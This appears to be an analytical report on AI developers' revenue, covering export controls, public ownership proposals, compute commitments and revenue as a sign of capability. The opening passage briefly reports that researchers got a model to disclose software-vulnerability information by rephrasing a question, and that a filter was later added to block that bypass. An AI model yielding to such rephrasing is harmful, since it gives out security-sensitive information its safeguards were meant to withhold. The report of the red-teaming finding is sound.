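The export controls of June 2026 show that restricting foreigners' access to a model can also halt domestic sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and that the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to both three days later. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer. Commerce lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported method of bypassing its safeguards in more than 99% of cases.

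Amazon reportedly started the episode. Its researchers got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question and took the finding to the White House, according to Fortune (2026). The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies could become unofficial regulators of frontier AI. A lab's access to its customers might then depend partly on a company that also wants to sell to those customers.

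The immediate loss of revenue was probably small. FutureSearch's median forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 was $93 billion both before and after the order. Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on older models that the order did not cover. The forecast comes from a single source, but Anthropic's accounts are consistent with it, since nearly all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled.

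A permanent ban would have cost more, because the new models sold for $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus. FutureSearch gave a 15% chance that customers would be unable to buy a model of that class in May 2027. It cut its low-end estimate of what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion. Once the order ended, it raised the estimate only to about $720 billion, because investors had learned that the government could switch off the company's best product at short notice.

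Fortune suggested that the US controls might lead foreign customers to turn to suppliers in their own countries and make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese open-weight models become more attractive when Washington can interrupt access to American ones, because customers can keep using models they have downloaded. If many foreign buyers switched to avoid interruptions, American labs would lose sales even after the controls ended.

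Anthropic warned in its prospectus that new American rules could stop it from serving customers with links to China, and that Beijing could restrict American models in return (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). It also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

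### Public stakes in AI companies

Two plans for public ownership appeared in mid-2026, and they differ greatly in size and in how much control they would give the public. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund with voting rights and board seats, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that spring's valuations, half of OpenAI and Anthropic was worth about $909 billion. The bill had not become law when Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

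OpenAI has offered a much smaller stake. Sam Altman first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, according to Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the company's proposal to donate 1% to 5% of its shares to start a Public Wealth Fund without taxpayer money. Other leading labs would also contribute. The fund would be modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

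Trump told reporters on June 5 that the American public could become "a partner with the companies". His administration already held stakes in about 20 companies, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In July, the Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described OpenAI's talks as still at an early stage. A deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress.

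A donated stake would leave OpenAI's sales unaffected only if the government stayed passive. Sanders wants the public's representatives to be able to block harmful decisions, and they might block a profitable product. A government with a financial interest could also raise a lab's revenue. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn that regulators might be lenient with a company the government partly owned and that agencies might favor its products. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) sees the same danger but supports public stakes held by an independent fund with little or no voting power.

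#### What a stake would pay

A share in the developers pays little if they capture little of the value they create. Five percent of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or about $330 for each of America's roughly 130 million households. A fund that held this stake and paid out 4% of its value each year would send each household about $13 a year.

Even a stake as large as the one Sanders proposes might not change this by much. In the invented economy described earlier, AI creates $10 trillion of value a year, and one developer receives either $400 billion or $25 billion of it as revenue. Suppose 10% of that revenue is profit, the developer pays all of it to shareholders, and the public owns half the shares. The public would receive $20 billion a year in the first case, or about $150 per household. In the second case it would receive $1.25 billion, or about $10 per household,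 even though AI creates just as much value.

In the second case, most of the gains go to the people and businesses that use AI, and a fund that owns shares only in AI developers can't collect them. Households would benefit mainly through cheap AI and lower prices for other goods. A government that wanted to redistribute the rest would have to tax the companies whose profits AI had raised, or their owners.

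The fund might receive no dividends for years. Lichtenberg cites internal documents in which OpenAI projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and he calls a public stake in such a company "a bailout in a blazer". A donated stake costs taxpayers nothing at first, but a government that owned part of a failing lab might feel pressure to rescue it. Kalash would rule out automatic rescues. Where a lab has received public money or compute, he suggests that the state negotiate a share of revenue, which would pay something even when the lab made no profit. Few labs would welcome that, since their sales would not yet cover their costs.

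### How likely a takeover is

Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would not leave superintelligence to start-ups once they understood its military importance. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in June that he had been telling other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized".

Others expect what they call soft nationalization, in which the state gains control through many smaller measures and the labs stay in private hands. The Cairo Review describes three stages:

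1. The government learns what the labs are doing, through required reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters.
2. It gains a say over risky releases and over who may use the models.
3. It brings the labs into classified work and directs some of their capacity.

A takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. The crisis could be a model with alarming abilities in cyberattack or biology, a major training run that officials learned about too late, or a Chinese breakthrough. Military dependence on a lab's models could also lead the government to demand assured access and the right to overrule the company.

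Soft nationalization fits the events of 2026 better. The government used purchasing rules, an export order and voluntary reviews, and discussed minority stakes, but it did not try to buy a lab. It has less reason to pay more than a trillion dollars for a lab when it can already get early access to the lab's models and take them off the market within three days of release. But this restraint doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction, which depends on what officials do when AI becomes much more capable.

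Under soft nationalization, a lab keeps its customers but loses some sales to delays, bans and reduced trust. Its revenue could still grow quickly, as Anthropic's did. A state-run project could instead end commercial sales of the best models.

Many opponents of public ownership worry more about political power than about revenue. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that taking half a company's stock would probably violate the Constitution's requirement of just compensation, whatever Congress called it. They also doubt that a gift of shares can be voluntary when the government controls the company's permits and contracts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public, but he warned that state-owned AI could censor information and watch citizens on a vast scale. In *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize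 AI*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute predicts that a government that shares in profits will eventually direct the companies too.

These objections have influence in Trump's party, which makes a planned takeover less likely. They might matter much less after a disaster. Shareholders would also resist, although a lab running out of money might welcome a government buyer.

### How China's government steers its developers

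China's government has more power over private companies than the US government does, so it has less need to own them. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". Developers have to register their models, and officials can steer developers through security reviews, data rules and informal instructions. The state also allocates compute, buys AI services and brings developers into partnerships with state-owned companies. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies has urged them to invest in computing and support open-source work. China's current five-year plan includes government purchases of compute services and national testing of models.

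These policies could raise or lower a developer's revenue. Government orders add to sales, and subsidized compute makes it easier to survive on low prices. But if every developer can get cheap compute, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers. Official support for open-source work also encourages companies to publish models that any hosting company can sell. Still, some Chinese developers, including Zhipu, raised their prices in 2026, which suggests that the state was not holding all prices down.

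A takeover could damage the labs China depends on. These labs need skilled engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. It expects Beijing to consider stronger measures if an important lab resisted guidance, if there were a threat of war over Taiwan, or if an American lab crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, Beijing would probably start with stricter licenses, guaranteed government access and limits on foreign use. The developer would remain a private company and still report revenue, but officials would decide much of what it could sell and to whom.

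Kalash cites reports that India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, in return for public support that includes compute. Under this smaller version of public ownership, the company would keep its sales and the state would own part of any eventual profit.

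## Whether developers with low revenue could still build transformative AI

A developer that loses revenue to rivals, application companies or a government has less money for the compute it needs to make better models. In a feedback loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. If this loop is the only route to transformative AI, developers with low revenue will never build it, which would make the scenario self-contradictory.

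### How revenue pays for capability

The loop has four steps:

1. A developer uses compute to test ideas and train a model.
2. The better model attracts new customers or lets the developer charge more.
3. The developer spends what is left after serving customers on more compute, and points to its growth when it asks investors and lenders for money to buy still more.
4. The new compute goes into the next model and into serving more customers.

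Revenue therefore helps both as cash and as evidence for investors, though until recently it served mainly as evidence. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that investors were still covering the labs' losses in early 2026, and that revenue now pays for a growing share of their spending. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Forlini. The company wrote in its prospectus that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

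FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* estimated in 2025 that a lab with $100 billion of annual revenue by mid-2027 could afford the events of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. That was about 14 times what OpenAI was then earning. By August 2026, OpenAI's revenue run rate had tripled in a year to just over $40 billion. It would need to keep up that pace to reach $100 billion by mid-2027.

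Losing revenue to a price war hurts research more than losing the same amount to departing customers, because a lab with fewer customers needs less compute to serve them. The lab in the earlier compute example rents 1,000 megawatts at $12 million each. It earns $20 billion by serving customers with 400 of them and uses the other 600 for research. If half its customers leave, its revenue drops to $10 billion, but it needs only 200 megawatts to serve the rest and can still pay for all 600 megawatts of research. If it has to halve its price instead, its revenue also drops to $10 billion, but it still needs 400 megawatts for customers and can afford only 433 for research. Both cases ignore other costs, and the first assumes that the lab can stop renting compute it no longer needs.

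### How much the developers need to earn

#### Revenue that would justify their valuations

Peterson calculates from the spring 2026 valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in year ten, or $733 billion under more favorable assumptions. The calculation uses a discount rate, which is the yearly return that investors require, and a cash margin, which is the share of revenue left after all costs and investment.

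| Discount rate | Cash margin by year ten | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |

The discount rate matters more than the margin because most of the value comes from cash earned after year ten. If cash flow grows 2% a year from then on, each dollar of cash flow in year ten adds about $1.94 of present value from later years at a 15% discount rate, and $4.92 at a 10% rate. Raising the margin from 25% to 40% multiplies cash flow by only 1.6.

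Subscriptions could supply little of this revenue. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Peterson estimates that even 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in only $52.8 billion a year. API sales would then have to supply about $295 billion in OpenAI's most favorable case and $1.27 trillion in its least favorable one.

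The requirements have since risen with the valuations. Anthropic began trading at about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Interpolating between Peterson's results for $965 billion and $2 trillion gives a requirement of roughly $2.3 trillion in year ten for that valuation, or $610 billion under the favorable assumptions.

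But shareholders need these sums to earn a good return. A developer could fall far short of them and still build transformative AI, as long as it could pay its bills, which are much smaller.

#### Anthropic's compute bills

Press reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The highest figure comes from the November 10 version of its prospectus, covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

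| Date reported | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | At least $518 billion | Infrastructure obligations over about a decade, in a confidential draft | Peterson |
| October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion for compute starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125–150 billion for compute starting in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases signed up to September 30 and afterward | Rijo |
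| November 10 | $900.9 billion | Comparable commitments, updated | EconoTimes |

Rijo explains that the October filing left blank the figure that the November filing gives as the larger total, so the $330 billion difference does not mean that Anthropic signed that much in contracts in the week between the two middle dates. Forlini also lists up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic's own data centers. If the October total left both out, adding them brings it to between $788 billion and $813 billion, and other contracts would account for the rest of the difference.

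*Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) lists $213.8 billion of the company's commitments as conditional or terminable, which leaves about $680 billion. The firmest part is at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

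The timing of Anthropic's commitments matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than its revenue at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. The remaining $449 billion or so falls almost entirely between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic could pay these bills comfortably if its revenue reached the $190 billion to $200 billion it projects for 2028, but not if its revenue stopped growing now.

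#### OpenAI's deficit

OpenAI plans to spend much more than it earns, with a projected cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. The *Financial Times* reported that figure, which Reuters could not immediately verify (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*). According to *AI太烧钱* ("AI burns too much money"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), OpenAI projects that its revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Revenue would total $840 billion over the five years, while compute and infrastructure would cost $856 billion. OpenAI also expects to lower some prices in response to competition from Anthropic and open-weight models.

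On these figures, revenue pays for about three-quarters of OpenAI's spending and investors would have to supply the rest. If revenue were 20% lower every year, OpenAI would have $168 billion less. It could ask investors for $446 billion instead of $278 billion, or cut its compute plan by about a fifth.

The compute plan has some slack, since OpenAI has already raised it once. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors the $600 billion figure in February, and that its projected cash burn improved even as the compute plan grew. But OpenAI expects to use up the $122 billion it raised in March during 2028, and would still need roughly $156 billion more by 2030. Peterson cites reports that it was seeking $30 billion this autumn, about a fifth of that additional amount.

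### Whether someone else could pay

A state or a company with other income, such as Google or Meta, could pay for the compute. Dylan Patel says that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have until now paid for more than half of AI compute, and that they have begun to borrow because they already spend all the cash they generate. His firm projects that the whole industry will invest about $11 trillion between 2024 and 2029, with $6 trillion from cash and $5 trillion from debt.

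Google could probably keep developing frontier models if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped spending, because it trains its own and does not need their results. It would lose a large customer in Anthropic, which owes it at least $121.3 billion, but it would keep the chips and could use them for Gemini. If Google then built transformative AI and gave it away to sell advertising, its lab would have transformative AI but low revenue.

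However, Google's shareholders and lenders might not allow this. If two leading labs had just failed to earn enough from AI, shareholders could demand that Google go back to buying its own shares, and lenders could charge more interest. Patel says Meta recently borrowed at 5% to 6% and would happily pay 8%, but only because it expects to earn so much from the compute. Meta and SpaceX can also build data centers before they have a customer, partly because they know the labs will bid for the capacity later. Other companies' money is therefore a good substitute for one lab's missing revenue, but less reliable if the whole industry earns little.

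### How long existing money and data centers would last

Anthropic has enough money to operate for several years even if its revenue falls far short of its projections. Suppose its revenue stays at $68 billion a year, about a third of its projection for 2028. In the third quarter, its costs other than compute and donation charges were about $22 billion a year. At that rate, and with its scheduled compute bills, it would be about $25 billion short in the first year and $71 billion short in each year after that. It had $131 billion in funds in October, and CBS News reports that it raised $81.3 billion in its IPO. This money would last until about the spring of 2030 if Anthropic bought no compute beyond what it has already ordered and its lenders kept cooperating.

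Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its commitments on a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. The company has signed many more contracts since then, so its margin of safety may have changed.

Data centers can outlast the companies that rent them. Patel estimates that a data center lasts 15 to 20 years and a power plant 30. If a lab went bankrupt, the owners of its data centers would look for other tenants, and a surplus of chips would lower the rent. A developer that could not afford 500 megawatts of data center capacity at SpaceX's prices might then be able to.

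This reply holds for a while even if every frontier developer stops ordering compute. Sean points out that Anthropic pays its cloud suppliers as they deliver capacity, so an unfinished data center may never open if the lab cannot pay. The chips also become outdated much faster than the buildings. Patel says the newest ones do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Existing hardware could be enough to build transformative AI if it is only a few years away, but probably not if it requires many more rounds of growth.

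### Whether less compute is enough

According to Patel, most leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts of computing capacity, with ByteDance the main exception. Anthropic will have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much. Yet on Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel thinks the difference in compute has not mattered much so far.

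Even Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts at a time to pre-train Mythos, so a large Chinese developer could in principle attempt a similar run. Anthropic needs the rest of its compute mainly to serve customers and to work out what is worth training.

Followers may be able to avoid much of that second expense by learning from the leaders' papers, products and hiring. If the leaders stopped, followers would have to run more experiments themselves. Patel estimates that Anthropic had about 3.5 gigawatts in the third quarter and used half for research. A 200-megawatt developer with the same split would need more than 17 years to repeat one year of Anthropic's experiments. Many of those experiments probably lead nowhere, so a careful follower would need less time, but it would be very unlikely to match the present pace.

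Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by about threefold a year according to Dwarkesh Patel. The table shows how long a developer with too little compute would have to wait for better methods to close the gap, at that rate and at a slower one.

| Compute available, as a share of what the capability needs now | Wait if the need falls by two-thirds a year | Wait if it falls by one-third a year |
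|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 21 months |
| A quarter | 15 months | 41 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 68 months |
| One twenty-fifth | 35 months | 95 months |

Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs, so the table cannot show when it will arrive. But the table suggests that halving a lab's compute would delay a given capability by months rather than decades. If frontier developers stop spending, the slower column is the better guide, because many improvements in methods come from their experiments.

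China might eventually replace some of that research. It now installs less than 10% of the world's new AI computing capacity, measured in watts. Patel thinks it could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, though if it used domestic chips, that might provide only as much compute as 20 gigawatts of American chips. He also says China subsidizes its chip industry more than all other countries combined, so its compute could keep growing even if AI developers earned little.

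### AI that automates research

AI could reduce the money needed for progress by doing the research itself. If it chose experiments well enough for a lab to learn three times as much from each one, the lab could learn as much as before with a third of its research compute. Anthropic may be approaching a smaller version of this. In the November prospectus that Rijo describes, the company wrote that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

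Dwarkesh Patel imagines three to six years of progress in a single year once AI can improve itself. At the low end of that range, the 35-month wait in the table would shrink to about a year. A lab that reached this point with a few years of cash left would have a good chance of building transformative AI.

Automated research still needs compute, because AI researchers have to test their ideas too. A lab with low revenue would bid for chips against richer companies with equally capable AI researchers. It might fall behind them but still reach transformative AI later.

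If the leading labs ran out of money after automating research, a buyer could take over the model and continue the work, keeping only the data centers that research needs. If they ran out before then, the labs behind them would have to automate research themselves. The chance that the work continues therefore depends heavily on how far the leading labs get before they stop spending.

### Whether a developer could use its AI to earn directly

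A developer with transformative AI might not need customers for its models. It could use AI workers to run its own law firm, drug company and trading business, and keep the earnings. This would go much further than the applications and services that labs already sell. Profits from trading or drugs would not count as lab revenue as defined here, so the developer's lab revenue could stay low even though it was no longer short of money. Most of the scenario's consequences for its investors would then disappear.

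A developer that plans to make money by running its own businesses needs a lead over rivals. If two developers have equally good AI, both can open law firms, and they will undercut each other on contract reviews just as they did on tokens. A developer with a clear lead could charge a high price for the model anyway. Running its own businesses therefore does little for a developer whose revenue is low because of competition. It helps more when the developer has a lead but application companies keep most of what customers pay, or when the developer doesn't want to sell its best model.

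The developer also needs capital and compute. A megawatt that runs its law firm cannot serve its other customers, so if selling tokens brings in $50 million per megawatt, the law firm has to earn more than that per megawatt after paying for lawyers and insurance. Service businesses also have low margins. Peterson finds that Accenture turned 15.6% of its fiscal 2025 revenue into free cash flow, while ServiceNow, a business software company, turned 34.5%. OpenAI needs about $330 billion of yearly cash flow in Peterson's main scenario, which would take about $2.1 trillion in revenue at Accenture's rate and about $960 billion at ServiceNow's. AI workers could raise the margin by replacing paid staff, but only until rivals did the same.

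Governments decide who may sell medicines, practice law or hold deposits, and better AI does not guarantee a license. Patel expects politicians to go further and limit how much labs can use their best models in-house. Revenue from a new drug would also be delayed by years of testing, but Anthropic owes $70.7 billion within 12 months. Trading and software could bring in money sooner, though trading profits would shrink as rivals got similar models.

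A lab that lacks customers can partner with a company that has them, but it then has to share the income. OpenAI and SoftBank planned a venture to sell AI to Japanese businesses, with each side owning half. SoftBank's telecommunications company will include the venture's sales in its own accounts, while OpenAI can expect only a return on its half. Anthropic reportedly took a minority stake in a new company that installs AI systems for mid-sized businesses, with a commitment of about $300 million. If a developer's AI could build a sales force, win customers' trust and obtain licenses by itself, the developer would not need partners. The developer would still need enough time before rivals caught up, and enough cash to last until the new businesses made money.

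### Low revenue before and after transformative AI

Low revenue is a serious obstacle for a developer that hasn't yet built transformative AI, because it still has to pay for experiments and training. A revenue shortfall also reduces the compute available two or three years later. If only one lab falls short, Google or another rival can continue. If every lab falls short, existing data centers and better methods may still produce transformative AI, but it would arrive later, and much later if followers had to replace the leaders' research. A shortfall does less damage when the target was ambitious, since a lab that planned for $200 billion and earned $150 billion could still pay for a great deal of compute.

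Once a transformative model has been built, it can stay in use even if revenue is low. The developer, or whoever buys the model out of bankruptcy, only has to cover the cost of running it. At Anthropic's 2026 gross margins, prices could fall by about two-thirds before sales stopped covering that cost. But the developer could no longer afford to build the next, more expensive model, and investors might lose most of their money even while the existing one continued to transform the economy.

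The scenario is therefore most plausible if revenue, or the expectation of it, holds up long enough to pay for transformative AI and then disappoints. It is least plausible if revenue collapses across the industry while transformative AI still requires many more years of compute growth.

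## What high and low revenue say about capability

A developer could build transformative AI and still earn little, so low revenue does not prove that its models are weak. Forecasters, investors and lawmakers nevertheless use revenue to judge AI progress, and they have some good reasons to do so.

### What revenue shows that benchmarks do not

Customers pay for a model only if they expect it to be worth more to them than it costs. You and Bye call the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic "AI's most important number" and treat it as a practical measure of how useful today's models are.

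Benchmark scores can rise without a matching gain in usefulness. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers spend billions of dollars paying experts to write questions and sample answers aimed at the abilities that benchmarks test. A model trained on these may do much worse at jobs nobody wrote questions about. Patel admits that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work.

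Revenue is a sign of a model's usefulness because paying customers try the model on their own files, and together they cover far more kinds of work than any benchmark. Kahn notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Its revenue is therefore a more current sign of usefulness than sales under long contracts would be. The growth also comes from many customers. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year.

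Revenue has jumped when models became useful for something new. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew more than tenfold and reached $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a similar jump in 2026, and ask whether each new ability starts its own wave of adoption. If so, revenue can keep growing as long as the models improve. Otherwise, growth will slow as the market fills up.

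### Revenue in forecasts of AI progress

The simplest forecast extends the revenue trend until AI accounts for most of the world economy. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with about $20 billion of frontier AI revenue and assumes it grows 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this result some weight but admit there is "something silly" about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector leveled off. You and Bye also do a similar calculation and say it is not a reasonable forecast.

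*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the same method of extrapolating revenue would have predicted Tesla taking over the world economy. Whether AI revenue keeps growing depends on what happens to the technology, and past revenue is not enough to predict that. The objection is sound against a six-year extrapolation, but weaker against the more modest use of revenue as a measure of how useful models are now.

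By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had found a way to link revenue to capability instead of to the calendar. Using Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, it found that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points gained:

new revenue = old revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The forecasters then guessed how much the leading developer would be earning when it built an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They used that revenue to estimate a capability level and a date. They made separate forecasts from the length of coding tasks that models can complete and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three methods gave similar dates. They trust the speedup method most because the speedup an Automated Coder would bring is clearer than the revenue. They also point out that revenue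 depends on two things the formula leaves out, profit margins and how much compute a lab uses to serve customers.

Anthropic's revenue shows how noisy the relationship is. It grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Applied in reverse, the formula converts this growth into gains of 5.8 and then 2.5 index points, as if progress had slowed by more than half. The forecasters estimate the actual trend at 15 points a year, or 3.75 a quarter. Over the two quarters together, the formula gives 8.3 points, fairly close to the trend's 7.5.

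One lab's revenue also depends on its lead over rivals. Anthropic's slow quarter came when OpenAI's Astra impressed customers, and Mowshowitz also mentions data retention issues with Fable and claims that usage dips at that time of year. The labs' combined revenue is a better guide to the state of AI, because it changes little when customers switch between labs at similar prices.

Revenue has changed at least one capability forecast. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, cites Claude Code's sales among the signs that coding agents had improved faster than expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. When a reader asked about revenue at the end of 2026, the forecasters said a straight-line trend implied $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but they found it hard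 to believe that Anthropic could get so far ahead with less compute. By October 31, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion. It needed to grow 11% a month to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, and it had just grown 14% in a month.

### Dwarkesh Patel's argument from low revenue

Patel's December 2025 essay uses revenue to show what models cannot do. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks people would spend trillions of dollars a year on it. Written out in full, with two steps that he leaves unstated, the argument runs roughly as follows:

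1. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
2. If AI could do their jobs, employers would adopt it quickly.
3. Employers would pay a price reasonably close to the wages they saved.
4. Developers would receive most of what employers paid.
5. Developers would therefore earn trillions of dollars a year, but they earn far less.
6. So AI cannot yet do these jobs.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true. Patel argues at length for only one of them, that adoption would be quick. The argument also relies on unstated premises about price and payment, and these are the premises that fail when revenue does not track capability.

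#### How large the gap is

Patel overstated the gap when he wrote that the labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or too low by a factor of 10,000. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion at the time, and 10,000 times that is $300 trillion, more than twice the world's GDP. The table compares their revenue with three possible figures for wages. One of them, $50 trillion, is the figure Patel gave for all human wages in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, his February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive.

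| Yearly wages | Wages as a multiple of combined run rate, start of 2026 ($30 billion) | Same, October 2026 ($131 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 333 | 76 |
| $30 trillion | 1,000 | 229 |
| $50 trillion | 1,667 | 382 |

The October figure adds Anthropic's $81 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion, which comes from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The gap was about 3 orders of magnitude when Patel wrote and has since narrowed to between 2 and 2.5.

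A thousandfold gap would still support his argument, but the change since then affects his forecast. He expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 while still falling short of AGI. The two companies passed $100 billion in August 2026. Anyone who, like him, measures capability by revenue should now expect AGI sooner than they did in December 2025.

#### Whether employers would adopt it quickly

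Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled immigrants manage to join an economy immediately and that AGI could do whatever they do. The comparison is weaker for surgeons and lawyers, who often have to requalify before practicing in a new country, than for the many jobs without such a barrier.

Amodei agreed in the interview that AGI did not exist yet, adding that if Anthropic had a "country of geniuses in a data center", everyone in the room would know it. But he disagreed about how fast revenue would follow, and thought that even with AI that good, it might grow three- to fivefold a year, or perhaps tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue would take between 13 and 27 months to grow from $81 billion to $1 trillion. Revenue below $1 trillion would therefore be weak evidence about capability for the first year or two. If revenue were still below that level after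 five years, slow adoption would be a much less plausible explanation.

Economists tend to be more doubtful about speed. Ben Moll lists five conditions that would all have to hold for AI to cause explosive growth, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). One is that automation spreads through the economy far faster than it ever has. Another is that people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, which affects the price they would pay.

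#### Whether the price would stay near wages

Competition between equally good models would push the price of AI work toward the cost of compute. By Dylan Patel's figures, that cost is $10,000 to $15,000 a year for an AI worker that replaces someone earning $100,000. If the price fell to $12,500, an eighth of the wage, AI that replaced $30 trillion of human work would still bring in $3.75 trillion, so Dwarkesh Patel's conclusion would hold even at that price.

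Revenue might not stay above $2 trillion after another year of falling costs. If the price dropped 13-fold again, the same work would bring in about $290 billion. Employers would surely buy more at that price, but they would need to buy about seven times as much for spending to reach $2 trillion. Wages for the automated work would probably be falling too, which would further limit what employers would pay.

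#### Whether developers could supply the work and collect the payment

The argument also holds only if the labs have enough chips. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 10 gigawatts of capacity between them at the end of 2026. If each gigawatt could run a million AI workers and 40% of the capacity served customers, the two companies could supply 4 million workers. At $100,000 a year each, those workers would earn $400 billion a year. The companies therefore could not earn trillions in 2026 even if their models matched human knowledge workers in every respect.

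A fairer comparison for December 2025 would assume that the labs had 4 gigawatts of chips and used the same share of them to serve customers. Human-level AI on those chips could have earned at most $160 billion at human wages, about five times what the labs were earning. The shortfall still fits Patel's view that the models were weaker than human workers, but a fivefold gap is much easier to explain in other ways than a thousandfold one.

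Some of the money would also go to application companies or to hosts of open-weight models. Suppose AI can do all knowledge work, but after two years employers have handed over only a fifth of it. They pay an eighth of the old wages for that work, and half of that reaches the developers. If wages for all knowledge work were $30 trillion, the developers would receive $375 billion. That is in the range Patel expects by 2030 from models that are not yet AGI, so nobody could tell from revenue of this size whether the developers had built AGI.

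### How much a missed target or a trillion dollars should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's models are capable enough to transform the economy. The developer then misses its revenue target. The observer thinks a miss had a 30% chance of happening if the models are that capable and a 60% chance if they are not. (All these probabilities are illustrative.) The new estimate is

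(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 11%

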